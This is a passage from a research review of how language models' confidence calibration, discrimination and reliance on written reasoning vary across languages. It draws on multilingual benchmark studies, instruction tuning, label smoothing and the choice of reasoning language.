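*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models* (Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues, 2022) reported this gap before ChatGPT was released. The researchers trained mBERT and XLM-R, two models that can classify text in about 100 languages, on four tasks in English only and then tested them in other languages. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R's ECE was 7.3% in English and averaged 13.3% in the other languages. It was highest in Swahili, at 19.1%.

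XLM-R's error tended to be higher in languages with less training text. Its correlation with the logarithm of the amount of text was −0.80 and −0.85 on two tasks and between −0.4 and −0.5 on the other two. Grammatical similarity to English predicted the error better than the amount of text on three of the four tasks. Languages with little text are often also grammatically unlike English, so it is hard to say which matters more.

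Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, also trained their models on English, this time to answer questions about a passage. Averaged over five models, ECE was 7.3% in English and 18.0% in 11 other languages. The share of wrong answers was about 70% higher outside English, while ECE was about 145% higher. Models trained for a task only in English can be expected to do worse in other languages, so these early results may not carry over to chatbots, whose developers train them on requests in many languages.

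In *Confidently Wrong*, Krause, Tufa and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 1,000 trivia questions in six languages. A native speaker of each language marked whether each answer was right and whether it sounded confident. In English, 99% of the answers sounded confident and 83% were right. In Hindi, all of them sounded confident but only 13% were right. In Amharic, 72% were unintelligible and almost none were right. The researchers also measured confidence using the model's token probabilities, which had a weak to moderate link with correctness in every language except Hindi. In Hindi, therefore, neither the wording nor the probabilities reliably indicated which answers were wrong.

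The 2024 MlingConf study by Xue and colleagues measured ECE in five languages. Averaged over four tests and three methods, GPT-3.5's ECE was 23% in English, 30% to 31% in French, Chinese and Japanese, and 41% in Thai. Llama-3.1's was 23% in English and French and 34% to 35% in Chinese, Japanese and Thai. Discrimination hardly differed between languages. GPT-3.5's AUROC was between 68% and 71% in all five, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well in Thai as in English, even though it was much further from the model's actual accuracy in Thai.

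### Eight model families on multiple-choice questions

Zhou and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used 1,000 MMMLU questions in each of 15 languages and put eight worked examples in the same language before each question. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the option letter before writing any reasoning.

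| Model | ECE in English | ECE elsewhere | Difference (points) | AUROC in English | AUROC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | +18.5 | 80% | 64% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | +17.1 | 66% | 57% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | +10.3 | 74% | 64% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | +6.6 | 71% | 57% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | +6.1 | 75% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | +5.5 | 78% | 70% |
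| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | +1.6 | 82% | 73% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | −1.4 | 65% | 56% |

Seven of the eight models had a lower ECE in English. Olmo3 was the exception, but only because it was badly calibrated in English too. The bootstrap intervals for English and the other languages overlap for Phi, Qwen3 and Olmo3, so those three differences could be due to chance.

Qwen3 has the smallest gap of the seven, and Zhou and colleagues link this to its training text, which covers 119 languages, compared with 29 for its predecessor, Qwen2.5. Comparing two models from the same developer removes some other differences, but Qwen3's training text was also twice as large, so the number of languages may not be the cause.

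The difference in discrimination is more consistent. AUROC was 6 to 16 points higher in English for all eight models, and the intervals overlap only for Olmo3. In contrast, Xue and colleagues had found that AUROC barely changed with the language. Part of the gap between languages may arise because the same question is harder for a model in a language it knows less well.

#### Accuracy far below chance

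Some of the models' accuracies are too low to reflect ignorance alone. Mistral got 0.1% of the Bengali questions right and 1.6% of the Hindi ones, while guessing among four options would get 25%. The most likely reason is that the model didn't choose among the four letters.

Zhou and colleagues publish results by language for six of the eight models. Accuracy is below 20% in 14 of the 84 combinations of one of these models and a non-English language, and ECE in those 14 is mostly very high. They nevertheless count towards the averages in the table. Leaving them out and recalculating the averages gives much smaller gaps for the four models affected:

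| Model | Languages left out | Gap with all languages (points) | Gap without them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7 | 10.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 4 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Phi | 2 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The gap remains in all four models, but most of Mistral's came from languages in which it failed to answer properly. Poor calibration and failure to follow the answer format would both serve a Bengali speaker badly, but they need different remedies, because adjusting the confidence doesn't help a model that can't follow the format.

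LLaMA3's accuracy never fell below 20%, but the size of its gap depended on the scoring procedure. The gap was 18.5 points with letter probabilities, 6.9 with the probability of each option's full text, and 5.5 when the model wrote out its choice. The last two figures come from only 200 questions per language. The smaller gaps also don't show that the model's confidence was useful, because when it wrote out its choice, its accuracy outside English was 27%, close to guessing.

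#### Two doubtful rows

LLaMA3's published results in Chinese and Arabic are inconsistent. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23.1% and its average confidence 23.2%, but its ECE is 41.9%. Because the two averages nearly match, overconfidence at some confidence levels must cancel underconfidence at others, so each must contribute about 21 points to the ECE. Only 23.1% of the answers were right, so underconfidence could contribute that much only if nearly all the right answers had confidence close to zero, but their published average confidence is 22.2%.

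The figures in the Arabic row are implausible, though not impossible. Confidence was about 9 points below accuracy, while ECE was 33.1%. For these figures to fit the published Brier score, accuracy would have to vary between confidence groups by around 30 points either side of its average. Yet right and wrong answers had nearly the same average confidence, 31.7% and 28.0%.

The averages and the ECE may disagree because they use different definitions of confidence. Under the definition that Zhou and colleagues give for MMMLU, confidence can't be below 25%. When they compare the layers of a model, they use the option's probability among all the tokens in the vocabulary, which can be much lower. The Chinese average of 23.2% fits only the second definition. Without Chinese, LLaMA3's average ECE outside English falls only to about 22%, so the main result does not depend on the Chinese result.

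### Amount of text, or distance from English?

Zhou and colleagues also used Belebele, a reading test with the same questions in 122 language versions. LLaMA3's ECE was 4.0% in English and averaged 10.9% across all versions, a smaller difference than on MMMLU. They compared LLaMA3's scores with each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large web archive. Languages with larger shares tended to have better Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59, since lower Brier scores are better) and higher AUROC (0.66).

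They conclude that calibration improves with the amount of text, but the two correlations don't establish this. AUROC measures discrimination, and the Brier score depends partly on accuracy, which is lower in languages with little text. ECE shows a different pattern. In 30 of the language versions, including Zulu, Wolof and Lao, LLaMA3's accuracy was between 20% and 40% and its ECE was at most 6.8%. Its ECE was higher in German (13.4%) and Japanese (29.9%), where it got most of the answers right.

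The Yoruba results on MMMLU show this pattern, with low confidence matching accuracy that was close to chance. The correlations are therefore good evidence that LLaMA3's confidence is less informative in low-resource languages, but not that the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is larger there.

LLaMA3's calibration error on MMMLU differs more by writing system than by how much text a language has. Excluding English and the doubtful Chinese row, ECE averages 23% in the six languages that Zhou and colleagues class as low-resource and 21% in the seven they class as high-resource. Among the same languages, it averages 18% in those that use the Latin alphabet and 29% in the rest. Korean and Japanese have far more text than Swahili, but LLaMA3's ECE was higher in both. This agrees with the 2022 finding that distance from English can matter as much as the amount of text.

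### Overconfident or underconfident?

ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. On a Belebele subset, LLaMA3 and Aya, which Cohere built for multilingual use, had nearly the same accuracy, but one was overconfident and the other underconfident.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 68.6% | 58.3% | −10 points |
| Aya | 67.8% | 82.5% | +15 points |

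On MMMLU, LLaMA3 was close to calibrated in English and underconfident by an average of 6.7 points in other languages. Aya was overconfident in every language, including English. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the developers' priorities. Meta concentrated LLaMA3's later training on English, while Aya's developers aimed for wide language coverage and paid less attention to calibration. The explanation is plausible, but two models are not enough to test it.

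LLaMA3's underconfidence may also be partly an artefact. It was largest in Japanese, at 19 points, where the impossibly low average confidence suggests that some of the probability went to tokens other than the four letters. The underconfidence also varied by language. In Swahili and Bengali, LLaMA3's average confidence was within one point of its accuracy, even though its published ECE was about 24% in each. Either overconfidence at some confidence levels offset underconfidence at others, or the inconsistency in the Chinese row affects these languages too.

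Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident in a language can depend on the model and the kind of question. A translator or a doctor who learns only that a model is "poorly calibrated" in Hindi therefore doesn't know whether to trust it more or less than its confidence suggests.

### Multi-step maths problems

LLaMA3 looks very different on MGSM, where it writes out its calculations before giving a number. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by the margin, which is the average lead of the most likely token over the second most likely. The first two columns of figures below are theirs, for 100 problems per language. The last column, which is not in their paper, is the sum of those two.

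| Language | Accuracy | ECE (margin) | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64% | 18.0% | 82% |
| German | 55% | 26.2% | 81% |
| Spanish | 55% | 26.7% | 82% |
| Russian | 53% | 30.3% | 83% |
| Japanese | 45% | 36.9% | 82% |
| French | 41% | 42.5% | 84% |
| Thai | 41% | 42.7% | 84% |
| Bengali | 18% | 66.0% | 84% |

Adding ECE to accuracy gives the exact mean confidence only if the model was overconfident in every confidence group, because only then is ECE the difference between the two. If it was underconfident in some groups, the true mean is lower than the figure in the table. The Bengali figure can't be far off unless the model was underconfident on a large part of the few problems it solved.

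LLaMA3's accuracy falls by 46 points from English to Bengali, while its implied confidence stays between 81% and 84%. In the larger sample of 250 problems per language, accuracy falls from 66% to 14%, while implied confidence stays between 82% and 85%. Because the model's confidence is almost the same in every language on these problems, its overconfidence grows by nearly as many points as its accuracy falls.

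The margin is an average over the whole solution, so a fluent but wrong solution can score as high as a fluent and correct one. Similar margins in Bengali and English therefore don't show that the model was equally sure of its answers in both languages. The flat figures show that this measure of confidence gives almost no warning when a language is too hard for the model.

#### Other methods give a different answer

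The 250-problem sample allows a comparison of all four methods that Zhou and colleagues used.

| Method | ECE in English | ECE elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18.9% | 42.9% |
| Margin | 15.9% | 41.1% |
| Stated confidence | 12.8% | 23.8% |
| P(True) | 11.0% | 12.6% |

With P(True), the gap almost disappears. As a possible reason, Zhou and colleagues point to the English wording of the follow-up question.

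The reported figures make that explanation doubtful. Mean P(True) can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. In English, accuracy was 65.6% and ECE 11.0%, so mean P(True) was at least 54.6%. In Bengali, accuracy was 14.0% and ECE 12.2%, so mean P(True) was at most 26.2%, at least 28 points lower than in English. If the English wording had produced similar values in both languages, ECE would have been above 25% in at least one of them.

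LLaMA3 thus assigned its own answers a much lower P(True) in Bengali, where most of them were wrong, but the token probabilities of its solutions were not much lower. ECE doesn't measure whether P(True) also separated right answers from wrong ones within Bengali.

P(True) does not close the gap between languages on every test. On MKQA, a set of open factual questions, its ECE was 19.2% in English and 31.7% in other languages. Averaged over the four methods, ECE on MKQA was 17.6% in English and 35.4% in six other languages.

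#### The same model in another study

Xue and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on GSM8K, the English collection from which the MGSM problems come. The two studies have English, French, Japanese and Thai in common.

| Language | Perplexity, Zhou and colleagues | Perplexity, Xue and colleagues | Stated confidence, Zhou and colleagues | Stated confidence, Xue and colleagues |
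|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.9% | 22.3% | 12.8% | 50.1% |
| French | 40.1% | 29.6% | 24.4% | 35.3% |
| Japanese | 40.0% | 35.7% | 25.6% | 45.3% |
| Thai | 48.4% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 34.9% |

With stated confidence, English had the lowest ECE in one study and the highest in the other. Zhou and colleagues used human translations and a weighted average on the scale from 1 to 9, while Xue and colleagues used GPT-4's translations and took the number the model wrote. Either difference might explain the reversal. English was the best of the four languages in all the perplexity figures, but the figures differ in how much worse Thai was.

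The evidence for a gap on multi-step maths is therefore weaker than the 46-point table suggests. Average token probabilities don't reflect the fall in accuracy, so a program that relies on them will greatly overestimate accuracy in Bengali. But confidence can track accuracy much more closely when the model assesses the finished answer, and the results for stated confidence depend on how researchers ask for it.

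### How instruction tuning raises confidence

After the first stage of training, developers usually instruction-tune a model, which means training it on example requests and good responses. Most of these examples are in high-resource languages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) tested how this affects models' confidence in other languages. Huang, Lu and colleagues tuned three small open models themselves so they could compare each one before and after.

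The exam questions came from two collections, GlobalMMLU in 42 languages and MMLU-ProX in 29. The table gives averages over GlobalMMLU after tuning on OpenHermes, a public set of instructions.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 32.6% | 37.2% | 5.1% | 31.7% | 4.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.4% | 37.2% | 4.1% | 5.3% | 4.3% |
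| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 43.9% | 2.3% | 7.1% | 3.2% |

Accuracy rose by 1 to 5 points, but ECE also rose in all three models, most in the smallest. In Yoruba, the clearest case, confidence increased while accuracy stayed the same. Yoruba was not in the tuning data, and the models seem to have learned to answer more decisively in general without learning anything that would make their Yoruba answers more accurate.

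Tuning often damages calibration, but not for every model and test. On MMLU-ProX, whose questions have up to ten options, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 points after tuning, and Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0% to about 13%. Huang and colleagues describe the accuracy gains in low-resource languages as marginal or absent, but the figures here are averages over all 29 languages, so they can't confirm this.

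#### Label smoothing

The last column of the table comes from a change to the training target. Normally, training rewards the model for moving the probability of the correct token towards 100%. With label smoothing, the target is

target for an option = (1 − β) × (1 if it is correct, 0 if not) + β ÷ K,

where K is the number of options and β is a small number that the developer chooses. With β = 0.1 and four options, the target is 92.5% for the correct one and 2.5% for each of the others. Pushing the probability beyond the target now raises the penalty, so the model has less reason to become extremely confident.

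Huang and colleagues tried β = 0.1 with two sets of instructions. This lowered average ECE for all three models on both tests, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. It also needed no extra text in low-resource languages, an advantage where such text is scarce.

Label smoothing reduces overconfidence in general, but that doesn't necessarily close the gap between languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* reports a test of it on Google's Gemma 4 model. Overconfidence was higher outside English than in English, by 1.8 points with smoothing and 1.1 without it. The researchers treat a change this small in the gap as noise, so smoothing probably neither widened nor narrowed it.

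The effect of instruction tuning also depends on how researchers measure a model's confidence. Terranova and colleagues found that tuning generally worsened calibration when confidence came from token probabilities or agreement, but improved it when the model stated its confidence in words or numbers. A model needs to follow instructions well to give a sensible percentage.

### Newer and larger models

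Most of the models above are small or several years old. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, from November 2026, covers 25 models of 26 to 57 billion parameters, built on Gemma 4 and recent versions of Qwen. Developers trained these models specifically to give a probability for each option, so that other software could act on it. On identical questions, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower outside English, while confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower.

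| Language | Change in accuracy from English (points) | Change in confidence from English (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 |

Confidence fell less than accuracy in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language, which is a shift towards overconfidence. This shift was far smaller than LLaMA3's on MGSM, which may be due to better models, the special training or easier questions. Gemma 4 without the special training was closer to the MGSM pattern. Its accuracy fell by 2.8 points outside English, but its confidence did not fall.

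The underlying model mattered a great deal in some languages. In Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy on average, and their overconfidence grew by 5.3 points. Those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points on average, and their overconfidence grew by 1.5. In German, no group lost more than 2.2 points of accuracy.

On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3. Reasoning questions were an exception, since accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points. This is encouraging for multi-step problems, but the models chose among options without writing a chain of reasoning, and the logic questions were mostly machine translations.

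The size of the gap depends on how the questions were translated. Overconfidence was 1.9 points higher outside English on human-translated questions, but no higher on questions translated by a language model. Because the two sets contained different questions, the researchers also tested the models on both kinds of translation of the same questions. Accuracy was higher on the language model's version in all 23 comparisons, and overconfidence was lower. Such translations may stay closer to the English wording and so be easier for models to understand. A test made from them can therefore make a model look better calibrated than it would be on real users' questions.

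Terranova and colleagues published the other large comparison that month, covering 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters in seven well-resourced languages. ECE was significantly lower in English than in every other language tested except French. The link between language and calibration remained after they controlled for accuracy, so more wrong answers don't fully explain the gap.

They also found that larger models tended to be better calibrated, but size alone doesn't remove the problem. Zhou and colleagues found that the average ECE over 15 languages was 23.5% for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.1, compared with 22.4% for the 8-billion version.

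No one appears to have published measurements of calibration by language for the leading commercial models of 2026. Researchers could still measure it using stated confidence or the agreement among a model's answers, but they would need a test hard enough that these models make mistakes in English too.

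## How written reasoning and its language change confidence

Many of the measurements above capture a model's confidence before it reasons, but current models usually write a reasoning chain before answering. In English, writing a chain generally makes a model's stated confidence more accurate. When a question is in a low-resource language, models usually do better if they reason in English, although this makes the reasoning harder for many users to check.

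### What reasoning does to stated confidence

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six models trained to reason at length with ordinary versions built on the same underlying models. Each model worked out an answer, assessed how likely that answer was to be right, and picked one of ten confidence levels. The reasoning models did better on every calibration score in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test.

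Trivia questions give the cleanest comparison because reasoning improves accuracy only slightly on them. The table compares Qwen2.5 with R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model built on it.

| Trivia test | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 | 71.8% | 12.9% | 77% |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 72.7% | 4.2% | 78% |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5 | 51.7% | 29.7% | 72% |
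| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen | 49.1% | 19.5% | 75% |

On NonambigQA, the reasoning model was slightly less accurate but much better calibrated, so higher accuracy doesn't explain the improvement in calibration. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 gave a confidence of around 85% or 95% for more than 80% of the questions, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range.

Yoon and colleagues attribute the improvement to reasoning models considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. When the researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, calibration improved steadily as the reasoning got longer. Calibration got worse when they removed the alternatives and the returns to earlier steps. Ordinary models also improved after seeing examples of this kind of reasoning. The count of 33 may be slightly unreliable, because the published scores for two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, are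 identical to three decimal places on all six tests.

Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a similar effect in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. The model was regularly overconfident when it answered and then stated its confidence, but much less so when it had to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They suggest that a long chain lets the model try out several possible answers, much as repeated sampling does.

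### The dispute over longer reasoning

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident as they increased its reasoning budget. However, they measured a different kind of confidence.

The researchers' main test uses statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which experts label many findings with low, medium, high or very high confidence. They hid the label and asked the model to guess it. They called a model overconfident if its guesses were higher on average than the experts' labels.

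A model could guess "very high" for a statement that the experts labelled "medium" while giving that guess only a 40% chance of being right. It would count as overconfident on this test even if 40% of such guesses were correct. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about a model's confidence in its own answers.

The climate test also depends heavily on knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 48.7% of the labels right without a search engine and 89.3% with one. The labels are printed in public reports, so a search can find them, but extra reasoning can't supply a label the model doesn't remember.

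*Thinking Out Loud* (2025) compares the long and short reasoning chains that models wrote on difficult exam questions. Models were less accurate when their chains were longer, but they also stated lower confidence. Beyond 10,000 tokens, expected calibration error (ECE) rose modestly in small models, while DeepSeek-R1's stayed lower because its confidence fell more sharply. Models tend to write more on harder questions, so chain length may not have caused any of these changes.

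| Study | What differed | What the confidence was about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning model or ordinary model | The model's own answer | Reasoning improved calibration |
| Podolak and Verma | Chain before the answer or not | The model's own answer | A long chain reduced overconfidence |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Size of the reasoning budget | Experts' confidence in a statement | Larger budgets increased overconfidence |
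| *Thinking Out Loud* | Length of the chains models chose to write | The model's own answer | Very long chains went with slightly worse calibration in small models |

It is therefore sensible to have a model reason before it states its confidence, but ever longer chains of reasoning may not keep improving the accuracy of that confidence. This evidence comes mainly from English, and long chains may carry additional risks in a language the model writes badly.

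### Which language should the model reason in?

*Estimating Uncertainty from Reasoning* (Alfarano, Bacciu and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods of estimating uncertainty in 22 high-, mid- and low-resource languages. Models of different sizes and designs reasoned at length before answering two sets of human-curated multiple-choice questions. The study did not use another language model to mark the answers, which removes one source of error that can differ between languages.

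When the model was told to reason in English about a question in a low-resource language, its uncertainty estimates improved substantially, closing the gap with high-resource languages. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. This is useful for developers because changing a prompt is much easier than retraining a model.

The estimates are meant to help a system recognise when to withhold an answer. This mainly requires discrimination, the ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so better estimates don't guarantee better calibration.

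#### Writing or understanding?

Alfarano and colleagues take their result to mean that models largely understand low-resource languages but are weak at generating text in them. Other experiments confirm that writing a chain of thought in such a language can hurt performance. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) first told models to think in the language of the question. In Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, the two models below wrote at most 9% of their sentences in the requested language. When the researchers then began the chain with a sentence in that language, the share rose to at least 90%.

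| Language | Qwen3-14B, told | Qwen3-14B, chain begun | R1-Llama-70B, told | R1-Llama-70B, chain begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 71% | 84% | 86% |
| Bengali | 69% | 52% | 51% | 62% |
| Swahili | 48% | 24% | 63% | 62% |
| Yoruba | 42% | 20% | 40% | 36% |

Qwen3-14B's accuracy on MMMLU questions fell by half in Swahili and Yoruba, to no better than guessing among four options. Its English accuracy also fell by 6 points, so the procedure may have caused some of the drop. The much larger R1-Llama-70B lost little accuracy in Swahili and Yoruba and gained 11 points in Bengali, which suggests that the effect depends on the model. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) also reports that reasoning in nine other languages performed worse than reasoning in English, especially on maths problems with many steps.

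These results don't show that the models fully understood the questions. Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, studied models that already wrote most of their chains in English. They inserted a correct English translation of the question at the start of the chain and let the model continue. If the model had understood the original question, the translation should have made little difference. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-4B.

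| Test | English | Swahili | Swahili with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier maths | 96.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |
| Competition maths | 53.9% | 28.8% | 50.4% |
| Multiple-choice science and technology | 77.0% | 53.6% | 73.5% |

The translation removed most of the gap on all three tests. In one Swahili problem about oranges, the model wrote "This is confusing" in its chain of thought and then ignored the condition that one orange was bad. Across ten languages and five models, the quality of a model's translations into English had a correlation of 0.95 with its performance on the easier maths problems.

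The two studies may disagree partly because they use "generation" for different stages. Alfarano and colleagues include writing the reasoning chain, while Kang and colleagues mean writing the final response after an English chain. Writing the chain in English could remove many errors and still leave the misunderstandings that Kang and colleagues found.

They also measured different outcomes. If a model misreads a question and answers it wrongly but reports low confidence, its uncertainty estimate is still good. English reasoning could therefore close the gap in uncertainty estimation even if the model misreads the question. To settle this, researchers would need to measure both accuracy and confidence when the model reasons in English, with and without a translation of the question.

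The amount of misunderstanding also varies by language. On the multiple-choice questions, the translation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20 points in Swahili but by less than 4 in Bengali. An average over many languages could hide poor comprehension in a few of them.

#### What an English chain costs the user

A Swahili speaker who can't read English can't check a model's English reasoning or notice from it that the model misread the question. That reasoning often contains the only warning of a misreading. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (2026) examines maths problems that models failed to understand. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were unsure what the problem meant, then gave a confident final answer.

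Translating the chain of thought for the user would help, but translation is least reliable in the languages where misunderstandings are most common. More directly, the model could restate the question in the user's language and mention any doubt about its meaning. A user who notices that the restatement omits the bad orange knows not to rely on the answer.

A developer can also use these signs of doubt to decide when to translate a question. Kang and colleagues trained a detector for misunderstandings and added an English translation only when it detected one. Translating about 20% of the questions raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy on the easier maths problems from 81.1% to 88.0%, close to the 89.4% from translating all of them.

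English is less helpful for questions tied to a particular culture. A model that has not learned a local custom will not know it in English either. On the MultiNRC test, Fabbri and colleagues found that translating questions into English improved accuracy in maths but made almost no difference on average to cultural reasoning.

#### Choosing a method and a threshold

The best way to estimate a model's confidence depends on its size. Alfarano and colleagues found that methods based on token probabilities worked best in smaller models and stated confidence worked best in larger ones. Terranova and colleagues ranked stated percentages last, but they tested no model above 32 billion parameters and no low-resource language.

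Alfarano and colleagues also analysed how to choose an abstention threshold, the confidence below which a system withholds its answer. The results of Resck and colleagues show why this threshold must be chosen carefully in every language. They measured the probability of the answer letter after a reasoning chain, counting only answers in the required format.

| Language | Answers with a probability above 99% | Correct answers |
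|---|---|---|
| English | 93% | 67% |
| Yoruba | 63% | 31% |

With a confidence threshold of 99%, a system would show users 63% of the Yoruba answers. Only 31% of all the Yoruba answers were correct, so at least half of those shown would be wrong. In English, at least 28% of the answers shown would be wrong. The same threshold protects users much less in Yoruba, even though it withholds more answers.

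A threshold that works on a small set of test questions may also fail on new ones. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026), a study of using a single threshold across languages, points to statistical methods that guarantee a limit on errors even with small samples, but notes that its own fitted thresholds lack such a guarantee.

### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model's written reasoning is useful for judging its answer only if the reasoning affects the answer. Resck and colleagues proposed the Reliance Hypothesis, which is that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't recall the answer. For example, a model that recalls a medical fact in English can answer correctly despite a mistake in its reasoning. If it can't recall the fact in Yoruba, the same mistake may lead to a wrong answer. In maths, the model has to calculate in any language, so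 its reliance on the reasoning should depend less on how much text is available in that language.

They tested this with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters and the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. Half of the subjects mainly tested knowledge, and half tested logic or maths. After each model had answered, the researchers damaged its chain in one of four ways:

- They kept only the first third of the chain.
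- They replaced every character with a dot.
- They had another model replace one word with its opposite.
- They had another model rewrite the first three-quarters, and the original model then completed the chain.

They then measured how far the probability of the original answer fell:

reliance = log(probability before) − log(probability after).

Reliance is 0.68 if the probability falls from 99% to 50%, and zero if it doesn't change. The table shows how much average reliance changed for every tenfold increase in the text available in a language.

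| Damage to the chain | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first third | −0.08 | +0.24 |
| Replace with dots | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Reverse one word | −0.16 | +0.01 |
| Rewrite | −0.22 | −0.03 |

A negative slope means that models relied more on the chain in languages with less text. On knowledge questions, the slope was negative and statistically significant for every kind of damage except cutting the chain to its first third. No slope was significantly negative on reasoning questions. Reversing one word in the chain cut the answer's probability on knowledge questions by a factor roughly three times as large in Yoruba as in English (an observed difference in reliance of 1.2).

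Models relied on their written reasoning for more answers in low-resource languages, but not more heavily for each answer. On knowledge questions, reversing a word in the reasoning lowered the answer's probability by more than about 1% in relative terms for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. Because this threshold is so small, most of these answers stayed the same. On questions about world religions, the share of answers that changed rose from 2% in English to about 10% in Yoruba.

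On reasoning questions, the mistake also affected more answers in languages with less text. But it affected each of those answers less on average, so overall reliance stayed flat.

The greater reliance seen on knowledge questions is better established than the contrast with reasoning questions. The model that edited the chains changed a single word, as instructed, in only 49% to 67% of cases, depending on the language. When Resck and colleagues kept only those cases, the trend on knowledge questions remained significant, but its difference from the trend on reasoning questions did not. The same happened when they left out Aya and Llama, which produced few usable answers in Yoruba.

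The flat result for reasoning may also not hold for models that write long chains. Zhao and colleagues tested such models and found that they relied on the chain more in languages other than English, and that larger models relied on it less.

#### Does low confidence explain the reliance?

Models are less confident in languages with less text, which might be why they rely more on their written reasoning in those languages. Resck and colleagues checked this with a mediation test. They estimated the link between the amount of text and reliance, then estimated it again among cases with similar confidence. If the amount of text affects reliance through confidence, the link should be weaker in the second estimate.

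For knowledge questions with one reversed word, controlling for the probability of the final answer removed 87% of the link, while controlling for confidence in the reasoning chain removed at most 5%. This suggests that the link depends mainly on confidence in the answer rather than in the wording of the chain.

The 87% is only a rough estimate, because confidence and the amount of text rise together across the eight languages. With some other kinds of damage, the same calculation removed more than 100% of the link, reversing its direction. Confidence also cannot explain the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions. As the amount of text decreased, the probability of the final answer fell at nearly the same rate on both kinds of question, but reliance rose only on knowledge questions.

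The link between confidence and reliance also disappears within each language. Languages with lower average confidence had greater average reliance, with a correlation of −0.97, but the average correlation among individual answers in the same language was −0.01. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend between groups vanishes or reverses within them.

Yoruba answers had lower confidence than English ones on average and were more sensitive to mistakes in the reasoning chain. But Yoruba answers with especially low confidence were no more sensitive than typical Yoruba answers. Developers therefore can't use low confidence to identify which individual answers depend on their reasoning chains.

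### When the chain and the answer come apart

Models sometimes reach an answer before they write the steps that lead to it, which researchers call latent reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested for it in 11 languages by cutting chains short at different points and asking for an answer at once. Their score counts correct answers that had not yet appeared in the chain:

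latent reasoning score = average over cut-off points of (accuracy × share of correct answers not yet written).

On school maths, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 0.53 in English and 0.30 in Swahili. The lower Swahili score reflects fewer correct answers, not earlier written answers. The model's average accuracy over the cut-off points was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. Dividing each score by the accuracy in that language gives 71% for English and 79% for Swahili, so correct answers were slightly more likely to come before the written answer in Swahili.

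Memory accounts for part of the model's success without a chain of thought. Liu and colleagues changed one number in each problem that the model had solved this way. When it again answered without a chain of thought, the model gave the old answer to 32% of the changed problems in English and 37% in Swahili, although the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of them.

On competition maths, the latent reasoning score was only 0.06 in English and 0.00 in Swahili. Models seem to rely more on the written steps when problems are hard, which makes those steps more relevant to judging the answer.

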